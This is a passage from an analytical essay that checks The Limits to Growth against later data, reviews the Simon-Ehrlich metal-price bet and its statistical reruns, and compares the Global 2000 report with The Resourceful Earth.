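### Thirty and fifty years of data

Turner compared data for 1970 to 2000 with the standard run, the run with every technology and a stabilized run. He scaled most of the data to match the model in 1970 and measured how far the two diverged afterwards. The standard run fitted best, with a typical error below 20 percent on every variable except the death rate. Its population curve was very close to the data, partly because errors in the birth and death rates cancelled out.

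The test was weak for resources, whose depletion causes the collapse in the standard run. Turner counted only energy and treated metals as unlimited. His estimates of the original energy supply ranged from 60,000 to 150,000 exajoules, so between 76 and 91 percent was left in 2000. The other two scenarios fall within that range. The standard run falls slightly below it, because it uses up resources faster than even the low estimate implies.

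Turner measured pollution as carbon dioxide above its 1900 level. It rose to 2.7 times its 1970 value, compared with a little over three times in the standard run. But pollution does almost no harm in World3 at that level. It must reach 40 times its 1970 level to shorten lives by 10 percent, so the data could not show whether the harm would follow. Turner accepted that full confirmation would require either the collapse itself or good independent evidence about the thresholds. Climate change does support the concern in The Limits to Growth about pollution with long delays, although Nordhaus (1992) noted that quieter scientific studies of the time had also identified it as a potential problem.

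*The Limits to Growth model* (Herrington, 2022) describes a later comparison of data with four scenarios from an updated version of World3. The comparison comes from her thesis, *Update to Limits to Growth*, which appeared under the surname Branderhorst (2020). She expected the standard run to fit best, but the closest fits were the run with doubled resources, which ends in a steep decline, and the run with every technology, which ends in a moderate one. The data could not separate these two because they diverge clearly only after 2020. She warned that a few more years of data could reverse the ranking.

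Evidence can favor one scenario over another only where they differ. Every scenario in the book has the world economy still growing in 2000, and so would a cornucopian forecast with no collapse. If two curves stay close together until 2020 and then separate, data up to 2020 will fit both. The good fit shows that the MIT team got the growth phase roughly right, which was an achievement given that official energy forecasts from the same years overshot by 60 percent or more. But data from the growth phase cannot test what the model implies about the decline.

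### Moving the peaks

In *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2023), Nebel, Kling and colleagues looked for constants that would make World3 fit the record better. They chose 35 constants in the 2005 version and had a program search for the values that best matched eight sets of data, mostly covering the past fifty years. They measured error as the typical gap between model and data, divided by the average of the data. Recalibration reduced the total error from 0.332 in the standard run to 0.272. The run with doubled resources had a total error of 0.347, so the difference between the two older scenarios was smaller than the improvement from recalibration.

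The new constants deserve some suspicion. The 30 percent increase in initial resources is plausible. But the delay before pollution takes effect rose from 20 years to about 116, and the share of working-age people in the labor force rose to 1.02, which would mean more workers than working-age people. Optimizing only for fit does not rule out such values. The fit also got worse for food and human welfare, although it improved overall.

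In the recalibrated run, food and population peak a few years later than in the standard run, and pollution peaks about 50 years later. Industrial output peaks higher but slightly earlier. Nebel and colleagues put the collapse between 2024 and 2030 and attribute it to resource depletion, though they warn that the timing is unreliable.

Recalibration keeps the pattern of overshoot and collapse but changes the dates. If the model fits the pollution data only when the peak moves by half a century, the original run was a poor guide to when pollution would become a crisis. The MIT team can reply that they never vouched for the dates. But if researchers keep refitting the model, and the collapse is always a few years ahead, no data will ever count against it. The window of 2024 to 2030 is useful because it is narrow enough that data could show it to be wrong.

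Industrial output can be checked first, because its recalibrated peak falls at about the time the paper appeared. Nebel and colleagues acknowledged that the actual index showed slower growth but no turning point. World manufacturing output continued to grow in 2023 and 2024. That growth does not rule out the predicted fall, because output changes little near the top of a curve. If output is still rising in 2030, the recalibrated run will have failed.

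### Did the authors make a forecast?

Meadows and colleagues wrote that "none of these computer outputs is a prediction", and this is true of the individual runs, which are scenarios. Critics who say the book predicted collapse by 2000 are wrong. Turner found this mistake in newspapers, textbooks and a report by the United Nations Environment Programme.

The text around the graphs is less cautious. The authors wrote that without a major change in the present system, growth would "certainly stop within the next century, at the latest". Elsewhere they suspected, with no such condition, that it could not continue for another hundred years. They called a sudden decline the most probable result of present trends and asked society to act on that belief. This amounts to a forecast with a deadline of about 2072, so it is too early to judge. The population growth rate has already fallen by more than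 half, so the trends have not continued unchanged. If no collapse comes, defenders of the book can say that the condition was not met.

The Limits to Growth predicted a "desperate land shortage before the year 2000" if population growth and the land needed per person stayed the same. Population growth slowed, but land per person changed more, falling from about 0.4 hectares to about 0.25 as yields rose. The book had allowed for this, calculating that each doubling of yields would postpone the shortage by about 30 years. As with the famine Ehrlich predicted, the main error was underestimating how much farmers could grow, though The Limits to Growth stated that its prediction depended on this and Ehrlich's prologue did not.

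### The value judgment in the structure

The Limits to Growth states some of its values openly. It says that anyone who calls one run "better" than another is inserting personal preferences, and it states its own preference for a world that avoids sudden collapse and meets everyone's basic needs. It also says that it uses the most optimistic figure wherever there was doubt. A 250-year supply is certainly generous beside the known reserves of copper or oil, so the size of the resource stock does not by itself suggest a wish to find a crisis.

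A more important choice was which quantities would grow on their own. In World3, population and capital compound automatically, but technology has no stock or growth loop of its own. The equations include some progress in farming and mining. The modelers had to add anything beyond that themselves, and in the 1972 runs they added it once, by a fixed factor. Compounding growth will always overtake an improvement that does not compound. Habits and institutions also stay the same unless the modelers change them. With this structure, only a deliberate limit on growth could prevent the collapse.

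The modelers had reasons for this choice. Contraceptives and oil rigs do different things, so a single variable for technology would have been crude, and new inventions have costs and side effects. But The Limits to Growth also called technological optimism the "most dangerous reaction" to its findings, because it could divert people from limiting growth. That is a judgment about which mistake would be worse, and it favors a model that assumes little benefit from future technology. Boyd and the Sussex group made an equally large assumption in the other direction, that technology would keep compounding.

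None of this proves that values distorted anyone's conclusions. Forrester had spent years studying systems that react too late, and had explained waves of hiring and layoffs in companies as a form of overshoot. He might have seen the same danger in the world economy whatever he hoped for. In 1972 nobody had evidence that could establish the rate of invention for the next hundred years, so each side had to assume one.

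## The bet between Julian Simon and Paul Ehrlich

World3 measures a resource by how much of it remains in the ground. Julian Simon thought it should be measured by its price instead, and in 1980 he persuaded Paul Ehrlich to bet on resource prices. Unlike in most disputes between Malthusians and cornucopians, the two men agreed in advance on a number, a date and a rule for deciding the winner.

### Why Simon expected prices to fall

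People want copper to carry electricity or water, and they will use aluminum or plastic if those do the job. Simon therefore argued in *The Ultimate Resource* that the tonnage left in the ground is a poor guide to scarcity and that price is a better one, because it reflects what people must give up to get the material.

In Simon's theory, a shortage raises a material's price, which leads people to search for new deposits and substitutes, and the search eventually makes the material cheaper than before. Most searchers will fail, at their own expense, but a few succeed. Simon concluded in *Resources and Population* (1996) that their discoveries leave people better off than if the shortage had never happened.

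Simon accepted that war, weather or politics could push prices up for a time, and he thought the process worked well only where people had secure property and could trade freely. He did not say how long prices might stay up, so his theory could have survived a decade of rising prices. The fall in prices during the decade of the bet was therefore only weak evidence for his theory.

### The terms and the result

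Ehrlich once said he would "take even money that England will not exist in the year 2000". Simon answered in *Social Science Quarterly* with a challenge that Our World in Data quotes. He offered to bet $10,000 that the cost of raw materials not controlled by governments "will not rise in the long run". His opponent could choose the materials and any date more than a year away.

Ehrlich took up the challenge with two colleagues, John Holdren and John Harte. *Simon vs Ehrlich* reproduces their reply, which said they would accept the "astonishing offer before other greedy people jump in". They chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and worked out how much of each metal $200 would buy on September 29, 1980. Simon would pay the difference if the same quantities cost more than $1,000 ten years later, adjusted for inflation, and Ehrlich's group would pay it if they cost less. The group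 complained that Simon had cut the stake from $10,000 to $1,000.

The terms favored Ehrlich in one respect. A price can't fall below zero, so his group could lose at most the original $1,000, corrected for inflation, while Simon's possible loss had no limit.

In 1990 the metals cost $1,003.93, as Marian Tupy and Gale Pooley report in Cato Unbound's *Resources Are More Abundant Than Ever, and People Are the Reason* (2021). To keep up with inflation, they would have had to cost $1,580. Ehrlich owed Simon the difference and mailed him a check for $576.07, signed by his wife Anne. Because the check was in 1990 dollars, it represents a real price fall of 36 percent, not the 58 percent people sometimes assume.

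All five metals had become cheaper in real terms. Our World in Data compares average prices for the two years:

| Metal | Real price in 1990 compared with 1980 |
|---|---|
| Tungsten | More than 60% lower |
| Tin | More than 60% lower |
| Copper | About 20% lower |
| Nickel | Slightly lower |
| Chromium | Slightly lower |

The results for nickel and chromium were close on these figures, and both metals would have shown a price increase if the bet had ended in 1989. The September prices that the bettors used were worse for Ehrlich. Chromium fell from $3.90 a pound to $3.70, a drop of about 40 percent after inflation.

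Some causes of the fall in prices had little to do with Simon's theory. Donella Meadows (1991), lead author of *The Limits to Growth*, reported the argument that metal prices were at a peak in 1980 because the second oil shock had raised the cost of everything that takes a lot of energy to produce. Earlier prices support this. In 1980 dollars, the same quantities of metal would have cost about $640 in the late 1950s, and they cost about that again in 1990. Other causes fit the theory well. Optical fibers were replacing copper wire, and food companies were switching from tin to aluminum and plastic.

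Tin was an odd choice for a bet that was supposed to exclude materials under government control. Carlin's price history, *Tin*, lists a series of international agreements meant to manage the market from 1956 until 1985, when the system and the price collapsed. Even without tin, Ehrlich would have owed Simon about $349, because the other four metals cost about $915 and would have had to cost $1,264 to keep up with inflation.

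At first, Ehrlich told reporters that the bet meant nothing, and compared Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and says how well things are going as he passes the tenth floor. He still thought metal prices would rise "eventually", but gave no date. A friend of his recalls in Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and The Bet* (2026) that Ehrlich later admitted he had not known enough economics in 1980 to appreciate how strongly markets can push prices down.

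### Would Simon have won in another decade?

Several economists have rerun the bet over other periods to see whether Simon was lucky. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, used American government data on the five metals from 1900 to 2008. For each of 99 starting years, they imagined spending an equal sum on each metal and calculated the basket's real value ten years later. Ehrlich would have won 61.6 percent of these ten-year bets, with an average gain of 12.8 percent. The period the two men actually chose was among the fifteen worst for him.

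In *Better lucky than good* (2022), Ross Emmett and Jesse Grabowski treated the bet as a short sale, in which a seller promises to deliver goods later at today's price and profits if the price falls. They concluded that Ehrlich should win more often than not if he chooses his metals carefully. Ehrlich won 63 percent of the time in their simulation, according to an economist's summary, Sex, Drugs and Economics' *More evidence that Julian Simon was lucky in the Simon-Ehrlich bet* (2022). Emmett and Grabowski also thought that Simon had taken an unnecessary risk by letting his opponent pick only a few materials. A general downward trend, if there is one, shows up more reliably in a broad basket than in five metals, whose prices can easily rise by chance.

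Pooley and Tupy sided with Simon in Human Progress' *Luck or Insight?* (2020). They replaced real prices with "time prices", the hours someone must work to buy an item. If a $1 item rises to $1.10 while the buyer's wage rises from $10 to $12 an hour, its time price falls from 6 minutes to 5.5. Using the pay of American blue-collar workers, they found that Simon would have won the bet in 54.2 percent of the windows between 1900 and 2019.

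Our World in Data scored each metal separately, decade by decade, and found that Simon and Ehrlich would each have won about half the time.

| Rerun | Method | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Kiel and colleagues | Real price of an equal-dollar basket, 99 windows | Ehrlich, 61.6% |
| Emmett and Grabowski | Simulated repetitions of the bet | Ehrlich, 63% |
| Pooley and Tupy | Time price of the five metals, 110 windows | Simon, 54.2% |
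| Our World in Data | Real price of each metal on its own, by decade | About even |

The choice between real prices and time prices accounts for much of the disagreement. Suppose wages rise 2 percent a year faster than other prices. A metal whose real price never changes will then become 18 percent cheaper in hours of work every ten years, so Simon would win a bet on time prices. Time prices are a sensible measure of what workers can afford, but they fall whenever workers become more productive at anything, so they can't show whether metals are getting scarcer compared with other goods. Kiel and colleagues used real prices, as Simon and Ehrlich had agreed to do in their contract.

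Pooley and Tupy improved Simon's record further by applying a clause that voided the bet if the United States was at war when the bet ended. Removing the war years left 73 windows, of which Simon won 69.9 percent. But they counted the War on Terror as a war, which excluded years from the commodity boom of the 2000s. Those years gave Ehrlich some of his best results, and the war had little to do with metal prices. Kirchner (2025), in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, attributes the boom to the industrialization of China.

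### Overlapping windows and lopsided baskets

The ninety-nine windows overlap and cover only about ten separate decades. The window from 1900 to 1910, for example, shares nine of its ten years with the window from 1901 to 1911, so a single boom can make Ehrlich the winner in many consecutive windows.

The strength of this evidence depends heavily on how many independent bets one counts. If there were 99 and each were the toss of a fair coin, Ehrlich would win 61 or more only about 1 percent of the time, which would be good reason to suspect that the coin favored him. With ten tosses, he would win six or more 38 percent of the time, which is no reason for suspicion. An earlier count by McClintick and Emmett, which Kiel and colleagues quote, gave Simon five of the twentieth century's ten decades. The 25-year windows are even weaker evidence, because only four of them fit into the record without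 overlapping.

There is a second problem, and it would remain even with a thousand years of data. An equal-dollar basket tends to gain value when prices merely move apart. Take two metals that both start at $1 a pound, and suppose that someone spends $100 on each at the start of every decade:

| | Metal A | Metal B | Value of the $200 spent ten years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $1.00 | $1.00 | |
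| After ten years | $2.00 | $0.50 | $250 |
| After twenty years | $1.00 | $1.00 | $250 |

Suppose Simon and Ehrlich bet on a basket containing equal dollar amounts of two metals. In the first decade, the price of one metal doubles and the price of the other halves, so the basket gains 25 percent. In the second decade, the first price halves and the second doubles, so a new basket, again split equally, also gains 25 percent. Ehrlich wins both bets, although after twenty years both prices are back where they started.

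This happens because a price can rise by several hundred percent but can't fall by more than one hundred. In a standard model of prices, the logarithm of each metal's price has no trend, and its change over ten years follows a bell curve. If that curve has a standard deviation of 0.5, a typical move multiplies or divides the price by about 1.65. The average gain over ten years is then e^(0.5²/2) − 1, or about 13 percent, almost exactly what Kiel and colleagues found. If the five metals moved independently, Ehrlich would win roughly two bets in three. Real metal prices tend to rise and fall together, which would shrink his advantage but not eliminate it.

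A single price surge can noticeably change the average result when the bet is rerun over different periods. In an earlier draft of Kiel and colleagues (2009), the data ended in 2007 and the average gain was 10.5 percent. Adding one more window, from 1998 to 2008, raised the average to 12.8 percent. For one window in 99 to raise it that much, the basket must have more than tripled in value.

Pooley and Tupy's figures are lopsided in the same way. They report that the time price of the basket fell by 87 percent between 1900 and 2019, or about 16 percent a decade on average, yet Simon's average gain per window was only 2.2 percent. Most of that gap probably arises because large percentage rises outweigh large falls in an average.

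So a majority of wins for Ehrlich is about what one would expect if prices wandered without a trend. Our World in Data found an even split from much the same prices because it scored each metal separately, which removes the advantage that the basket gave Ehrlich.

### Metal prices since 1900

Simon was lucky, then, in the decade the bet covered, although Ehrlich chose it. Simon's original claim was about the long run, and the long-run record supports him more than Ehrlich. Our World in Data finds that the real prices of the five metals are not much different from their 1900 levels, although the world now produces 40 times as much copper each year and 250 times as much nickel. If growing consumption were using up the accessible ore faster than miners could improve their methods, such increases should have made both metals far more expensive. Tin is weaker evidence, since its output rose by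 only 226 percent, according to Human Progress' *Update on the Five Metals from the Simon–Ehrlich Bet*.

Simon also claimed in *Resources and Population* that natural resources, measured by their price, become less scarce "with every passing decade and century". This stronger claim has held up less well. Real metal prices have stayed roughly level for more than a century, and they rose in about half of the decades. Kirchner describes a broader index of 42 commodities that was lower in 2024 than in 1980 but has drifted slightly upward since 1950. Simon lost a later bet on the price of timber and paid early.

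Prices have moved sharply since most of these studies ended. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports that by April 2026 copper had reached record highs, tin had risen by a third in fifteen months, and tungsten had gone up sixfold. In a bet over those months, $200 of tungsten would have become $1,200, and Ehrlich would have won even if the other four metals had become worthless. The IEA attributes the surge in tungsten and similar minerals to new export controls and strong demand, and does not suggest that the ore is running out.

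Simon's theory predicts that such a price will attract new supply, and this has begun to happen. Shanghai Metals Market's *One Market, Two Prices* reported in October 2026 that the Sangdong mine in South Korea had started trial production in September, though smelters could not keep up with the extra ore. Simon would have expected tungsten to end up cheaper than before the surge, which has not happened yet.

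### The second bet

After the check arrived, Simon offered to bet again for $20,000. In May 1995 he claimed in the *San Francisco Chronicle* that "every measure of material and environmental welfare" had improved (quoted in Collins, *The Simon-Ehrlich bet*). According to The Scientist's *Notebook*, he challenged environmentalists to bet on "any trend pertaining to material human welfare". Three days later Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider offered to bet $1,000 on each of fifteen trends that they expected to continue until 2004.

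Econlib (2008) reprints the list. Five of the trends concerned the atmosphere: higher temperatures, more carbon dioxide, more nitrous oxide, more ozone near the ground, and more sulfur dioxide over Asia. Another five were declines in the amount per person of fertile cropland, soil, rice and wheat, ocean fish, and firewood in developing countries. Ehrlich and Schneider also predicted less virgin rainforest, fewer species, more deaths from AIDS, lower sperm counts, and a wider gap between the richest and poorest tenths of humanity.

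Simon turned down all fifteen. The economist Bryan Caplan quotes his explanation in Bet On It's *Truth Serum*. Simon said it was as if he had predicted better performances at the next Olympics, and his opponents wanted to bet on the weather or the condition of the track. He suggested measures of welfare he would have accepted, including life expectancy, calories per person, and consumption of fish, both wild and farmed.

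Simon would have lost badly if he had taken the bet. In *Care to Wager Again?*, Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak (2021) compared the fifteen trends with the data and awarded eleven to Ehrlich and Schneider and one to Simon, with three too uncertain to call. In a second part, they followed the trends to more recent years, and Ehrlich and Schneider's lead narrowed to nine to three. AIDS deaths, for example, rose until 2004, as predicted, but later fell steeply.

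But Simon would have won nearly all of the bets he proposed. Life expectancy rose from 66.1 years in 1994 to 68.7 in 2004, and fish consumption per person grew by 7 percent. He seems to have been wrong only about deaths from skin cancer. Both sides forecast well in 1995, and their forecasts were compatible. They disagreed about which quantities showed whether the world was getting better.

Simon had good reason to refuse some of the fifteen wagers, because a trend can get worse while people do better. His own theory predicts less cropland per person, since farmers who get more from each acre need fewer acres. Families burn less firewood when they can afford gas. A reader of Econlib calculated from United Nations figures that rice production fell from 96.5 to 93.2 kilograms per person over the period of the bet, and wheat from 100.1 to 93.6. Ehrlich would have collected $1,000 on rice and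 wheat even though the average person was eating more calories than before.

AIDS deaths are different, because a rise in deaths from a disease is a worsening of material welfare in any ordinary sense, and Simon had offered to bet on any such trend. Dirty air in Asian cities is also hard to dismiss as the condition of the track. Yet in March 1996 he was still advertising the offer to physicists: "You pick the trend, the country, and the future year." He decided what counted as welfare, so the offer was safer for him than it sounded.

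Ehrlich's side also chose cautious terms. In 1968 he had forecast hundreds of millions of deaths from hunger, but the closest claim on the 1995 list was a small decline in grain per person. Caplan takes this as proof that the prospect of losing money makes people more reasonable. It may only have led Ehrlich to choose claims he could win on, since people who offer a bet usually leave out forecasts they have come to doubt. Ehrlich and his wife wrote, in a passage Econlib reproduces, that bets were "a poor way to settle disputes about the human future" and that they had made theirs mainly to stop Simon from misleading the public.

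Legal Planet offers a better defense of the list. When copper becomes scarce, its price rises and somebody can make money by finding more. Nobody owns the climate or sells clean air by the ton, so when these deteriorate, no price rises to reward inventors for a solution. The process that Simon described can't start until a government puts a price on the damage or limits it directly. Simon accepted part of this argument. He wrote in *The Ultimate Resource* that governments must sometimes ensure that no group uses public goods without paying the real social cost, though he thought such occasions were far rarer than activists did. He therefore had less reason to be confident about carbon dioxide than about metals.

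However, Legal Planet goes too far in saying that in many respects Ehrlich won the original bet. He was right in 1995 that the air would hold more carbon dioxide by 2004, but his forecast about the price of tin was still wrong.

### What ten years of metal prices could test

The wager tested whether five metals would cost more, in real terms, in September 1990 than in September 1980. Ehrlich's group chose the metals and was wrong about all five. The bet did not test Ehrlich's predictions about famine, and the evidence against those comes from harvests and death rates. It also left out pollution, which can get worse while nickel gets cheaper, and it measured welfare only to the small extent that people's lives depend on metal prices.

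The bet is an imperfect test even of whether metals are running out. Meadows reported the view that prices barely reflect physical scarcity until a resource is nearly gone. In the chromium model in *The Limits to Growth*, prices stayed low for decades before rising sharply, so both Simon and the MIT team would have expected falling prices in the 1980s. People who held this view of prices thought Ehrlich should have bet on a physical measure, such as ore grade or the capital needed to produce a ton of metal. Simon could have replied that poorer ore doesn't matter if miners can process it more cheaply. Ehrlich could not escape his loss by arguing that prices were the wrong measure, because he had agreed that they would decide the bet.

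Simon did not think any bet could settle the deeper question. In *The Ultimate Resource* he traced the dispute to whether people see the world's resources as a closed system, in which whatever they use is gone, or an open one, to which human knowledge keeps adding. He wrote that the choice between these views was "not subject to scientific test". He conceded more than he needed to, because copper output grew fortyfold over a century at about the same price. That is good evidence that the closed view misled people about copper, though it can't show that the next century will go the same way.

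## Two rival reports on the year 2000

In the years when Simon and Ehrlich were betting on five prices, two teams with a similar disagreement each described what they expected the whole world to be like in 2000. Their reports covered many of the same quantities, so readers can compare their predictions for each.

The first report began in May 1977, when President Carter asked for a one-year study of "probable changes" in the world's population, resources and environment through the end of the century. Thirteen federal agencies took three years to complete it. The summary of *The Global 2000 Report to the President* (Barney, 1980) begins, "If present trends continue, the world in 2000 will be more crowded, more polluted". The world would also be less stable ecologically and easier to disrupt, and people would be poorer in many ways even though they produced more. The report sold more than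 1.5 million copies.

Simon wrote the reply with Herman Kahn, a physicist known for his studies of nuclear war who had founded the Hudson Institute to study the long-term future. Resources for the Future's *Limits to the Growth Debate* had already pointed out the antagonism to the idea of limits behind Kahn's earlier book, *The Next 200 Years*. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, sponsored the reply and announced it in *The "Global 2000" Juggernaut* (1983), a paper that reused parts of an article by Simon.

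The reply appeared in 1984 as *The Resourceful Earth*. Simon and Kahn kept the opening words of Barney's summary, "If present trends continue", but rewrote it to say the opposite. In the version in the University of Oregon's *Notes on Julian L. Simon and Herman Kahn, "Introduction"*, they predicted that the world of 2000 would be "less crowded (though more populated), less polluted, more stable ecologically", and that its people would be richer in most ways.

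### How the agencies produced their figures

Each agency used the models it already had, which the organizers had decided on early, according to Resources for the Future's *Entering the Twenty-First Century*. The agencies first projected population and national income, then used the results to project demand for food, fuel and minerals, and then estimated the effects on the environment. Because they worked in this order, a later result could not correct an earlier one. For example, the food model assumed that the fish catch would grow as fast as the population, while the fisheries experts expected it to grow little, if at all.

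Barney thought these gaps made the results too optimistic, because several models might rely on the same water or capital. Most of the large errors turned out to be on the pessimistic side. Simon and Kahn's side could not blame all of these errors on a failure to consider markets, because the agencies had assumed that technology would keep advancing rapidly and that rising prices would reduce demand.

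### The predictions side by side

The claims from *The Resourceful Earth* in this table come from its introduction and from a list of findings that Simon presented in 1983. The Christian Science Monitor printed the list in *Some conclusions from new study*.

| | *Global 2000* | *The Resourceful Earth* | Outcome | Closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population in 2000 | 6.35 billion, growing 1.7% a year | Such estimates are too high, because growth is slowing | 6.1 billion, growing about 1.3% a year | *Global 2000* on the total, *The Resourceful Earth* on growth |
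| Real food prices | Up 95% from 1970 to 2000 | Will keep falling | Fell | *The Resourceful Earth* |
| Real oil prices | Energy up more than 150% from 1975 to 2000 | No good reason to expect a rise | Oil about a quarter cheaper in 2000 than in 1975 | *The Resourceful Earth* |
| Forests in poor countries | 40% gone between 1978 and 2000 | Tropical losses far slower than that | Probably less than 20% gone | *The Resourceful Earth* |
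| Species | 15–20% extinct by 2000 | No evidence of such rapid loss | Under 1% of birds and mammals, unknown for insects | Probably *The Resourceful Earth* |
| Fish | Catch stays near 70 million tons | Catch keeps rising | About 130 million tons, including farmed fish | *The Resourceful Earth* |
| Carbon dioxide and climate | Nearly a third more carbon dioxide than before industry, with serious harm possible before 2050 | Recent changes may be normal oscillation | 32% more carbon dioxide, and a warming climate | *Global 2000* |
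| Nuclear power | Nuclear and hydroelectric output more than triples from 1975 to 1990 | As cheap as coal or much cheaper | Output grew about 2.3 times, and many reactors cost far more than coal plants | Neither |

The agencies overestimated the world's population in 2000 by only 4 percent, partly because two errors offset each other. They expected women to have 3.3 children on average, and the actual figure was about 2.7, but people lived longer than the agencies had projected. Their forecasts for cities were much worse. They expected Mexico City to have more than 30 million inhabitants, but it had about 18 million.

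The agencies projected that world food production would rise by 90 percent between 1970 and 2000, which is roughly what happened. They were also right about how far farmland per person would shrink. But they expected the real price of food to nearly double because farmers would need so much expensive fuel and fertilizer. The Virginia Institute's *Chicken Little Was Wrong*, a partisan account, cites an analysis of 18 food commodities, all of which became cheaper relative to other consumer goods. So the agencies were wrong about whether food would become scarcer by the measure that mattered to Simon, its price.

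Critics made the food forecast look even worse than it was. Moore (1985), in *Half-Truths and Consequences*, reported it as a rise of 5 percent a year, which would have more than quadrupled prices in thirty years. The actual projection works out at about 2.2 percent a year. Moore also said the forecast contributed to the 1981 Farm Bill, which fixed support prices years ahead on the assumption that food would become more expensive. Farmers then produced too much, at great cost to taxpayers. If he was right about the forecast's influence, this is another case of a mistaken warning doing harm.

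The Department of Energy's revised middle estimate for the price of oil in 1995 was $40 a barrel in 1979 dollars. The actual price was about $8 in those dollars. The agencies also expected world oil production to approach its geological maximum in the 1990s, but it was still growing after 2000.

Whether Simon was right about oil depends on the date chosen. In his list, he saw no persuasive reason for prices to rise "in coming decades", and oil still cost about $20 a barrel at the start of 2002. *Is The Oil Industry Repeating A Critical Error* (2018) reports that it reached $147.27 in July 2008, which is about $49 in 1979 dollars and more than twice the real price when Simon made his claim. The price collapsed within months, although many analysts at the peak had expected it to reach $200 quite soon (Austvik, 2009, *The generally misguided long-term oil price forecasts*).

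The forest figures are less certain, but the gap between projection and outcome is large. HumanProgress' *What Do the Numbers Show About Global Deforestation* gives the world's net loss as 0.35 percent a year in the 1980s and 0.19 percent in the 1990s, or about 5 percent over the two decades. The agencies had projected a loss of 17 percent of the world's dense forest. The net figures come from a United Nations survey that counts new plantations against cleared natural forest. The Center for Global Development also warns that the numbers come from national forest agencies, which use different methods and sometimes have political reasons to understate or overstate losses. For the tropics alone, the UN estimated losses of about 0.8 percent a year in the 1980s. At that rate, 15 percent of tropical forest would disappear in twenty years, which is serious but far short of 40 percent.

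Nobody can score the species forecast exactly, because most of the species the agencies expected to vanish were insects and plants that scientists had never described. The losses among birds and mammals suggest that the estimate was far too high. The Heritage Foundation erred in the other direction by comparing estimates for all species with a count of one known extinction a year, which can only be a minimum.

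*The Resourceful Earth* comes closer in five of the eight rows, but the five are not independent. The agencies expected expensive oil to make food expensive, for instance, so one mistake about oil accounts for two of the five. The rows also differ in importance, and readers will weigh them differently depending on whether they care more about the climate or the price of fish.

Several of the boldest claims in both summaries are too vague to score. Simon and Kahn predicted a world that would be more stable ecologically and less vulnerable to disruption, but wrote of these qualities that they had "no idea how one would measure them directly". They said the world would be "less crowded" because people would have larger houses and more roads, whereas Barney said it would be more crowded because there would be more people. The Heritage Foundation's paper gave evidence on pollution only from rich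 countries, where air and water were getting cleaner. Simon and Kahn conceded that pollution might increase in poor countries during early industrialization.

Their claim that people would be richer was much more accurate. The agencies projected that income per person would rise by 31 percent in India and 76 percent in China between 1975 and 2000, but it roughly doubled in India and grew more than fivefold in China. The agencies' pessimism was more justified in sub-Saharan Africa, where they expected food per person to decline. In a foreword to the 1991 edition, Carter wrote that the average African was eating 70 fewer calories a day than twenty years earlier.

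### "If present trends continue"

Barney wrote that the projections "do not predict what will occur." They showed what was likely to follow if policies, institutions and the pace of invention did not change and no major war intervened. EBSCO's *The Global 2000 Report Is Issued* likewise describes the study as an analysis of one policy option, no change, and on this reading *Global 2000* is a scenario.

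Other passages read like a forecast. The principal findings include the unconditional statement that hundreds of thousands of species "will be irretrievably lost". Barney also called the policy changes already under way "far from adequate", which gave readers reason to think that the condition would be met. Time's *A presidential panel finds the global outlook extremely bleak* quoted the opening sentence, condition included, and then called the report a forecast. The Christian Science Monitor's *US report alerts globe on dangers* summed up the report's conclusion as "Planet Earth is in trouble." In a comment that the publisher printed with the report, the columnist John Oakes called it "not a prediction but a projection", but he also called it conservative, which makes sense only as a comparison with what will really happen.

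Moore repeated a popular objection: a train will hit a man standing on the track "if present trends continue", but he will probably have the sense to jump. This is a good objection to a forecast that the man will die, but a poor one to a warning, because the warning may make him jump.

Barney's defenders can fairly excuse a failed projection as conditional only if its condition was not met and this explains the error. That defense fails for food, because farm technology kept improving much as the agencies had assumed and production grew as they had projected, but prices fell anyway. The phrase "present trends" does not describe their food forecast either, since Barney acknowledged "decades of generally falling prices" and expected the trend to reverse. For forests, the agencies seem to have misjudged the trend itself. They thought the world was losing 18 to 20 million hectares a year, while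 the UN later put tropical losses in the 1980s at about 15 million.

The defense works better for the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light, because people did change that trend. The agencies warned that chemicals from aerosol cans and refrigerators were damaging the layer. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to limit these chemicals, and they later phased most of them out. But scientists had been giving the same warning since 1974, so Barney's team deserves only a small part of the credit.

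Simon and Kahn also attached a condition to their forecast. They were confident that the physical world allowed continued progress, but less optimistic about "political and institutional forces", which might get in the way. If living standards had fallen, they could have blamed governments. In 1983, the Heritage Foundation was already attributing Africa's falling food production per person to governmental and other social causes. It may have been right, but optimists who exclude bad government from a forecast can excuse its failure just as pessimists can by excluding good government.

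### Where the optimists failed

*Global 2000* was at its best on carbon dioxide. The agencies expected the concentration in 2000 to be nearly a third above its pre-industrial level, and it was 32 percent above. They reported that scientists disagreed about the consequences, but many thought highly disruptive effects on farming could come before the middle of the twenty-first century. They also said that a rise of even 1°C would make the Earth warmer than at any time in the previous thousand years, and the world has since warmed by more than that. According to World Nuclear Association's *Climate Change*, carbon dioxide reached about 417 parts per million in 2021, one and a half times its pre-industrial level.

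Simon's 1983 list said that the climate showed no signs of "unusual and threatening changes". That claim was easier to defend then than it would be now, because scientists could not yet clearly distinguish warming from natural variation. But Simon and Kahn went further and concluded from the uncertainty that it would be imprudent to adopt expensive policies, partly because any problems would come "far in the future (well beyond the year 2000)". Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so waiting for proof makes the eventual problem larger. The Royal Society's *Climate change updates report* (2017) says scientists expect emissions to take the climate out of the fairly stable range in which human society developed.

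According to the University of Oregon notes, the remark about "normal oscillation" also applied to ozone. If so, evidence against it emerged in 1985, a year after the book appeared, when British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning severely every spring.

If carbon dioxide did prove dangerous, Simon and Kahn saw only two feasible ways to reduce it: use less energy or build more nuclear plants. They recommended nuclear power for acid rain too. Their answer to the climate problem therefore depended on their claim that nuclear electricity cost the same as coal power or much less, even in the United States, where coal was cheap. By 1983 American utilities were already abandoning half-built reactors because of their cost. France and South Korea did better by repeatedly building similar reactors, but the Financial Times' *A Bright Future by Joshua Goldstein and Staffan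 Qvist* (2019) called recent attempts in Europe and the United States "ruinously expensive".

Simon and Kahn were right that nuclear power kills far fewer people per unit of energy than coal or oil, even counting the deaths from Chernobyl. The government agencies were also too optimistic about nuclear power, although they worried about accidents and waste. They overestimated nuclear and hydroelectric output in 1990 by about 45 percent, which was a small error compared with those in official nuclear forecasts from the early 1970s.

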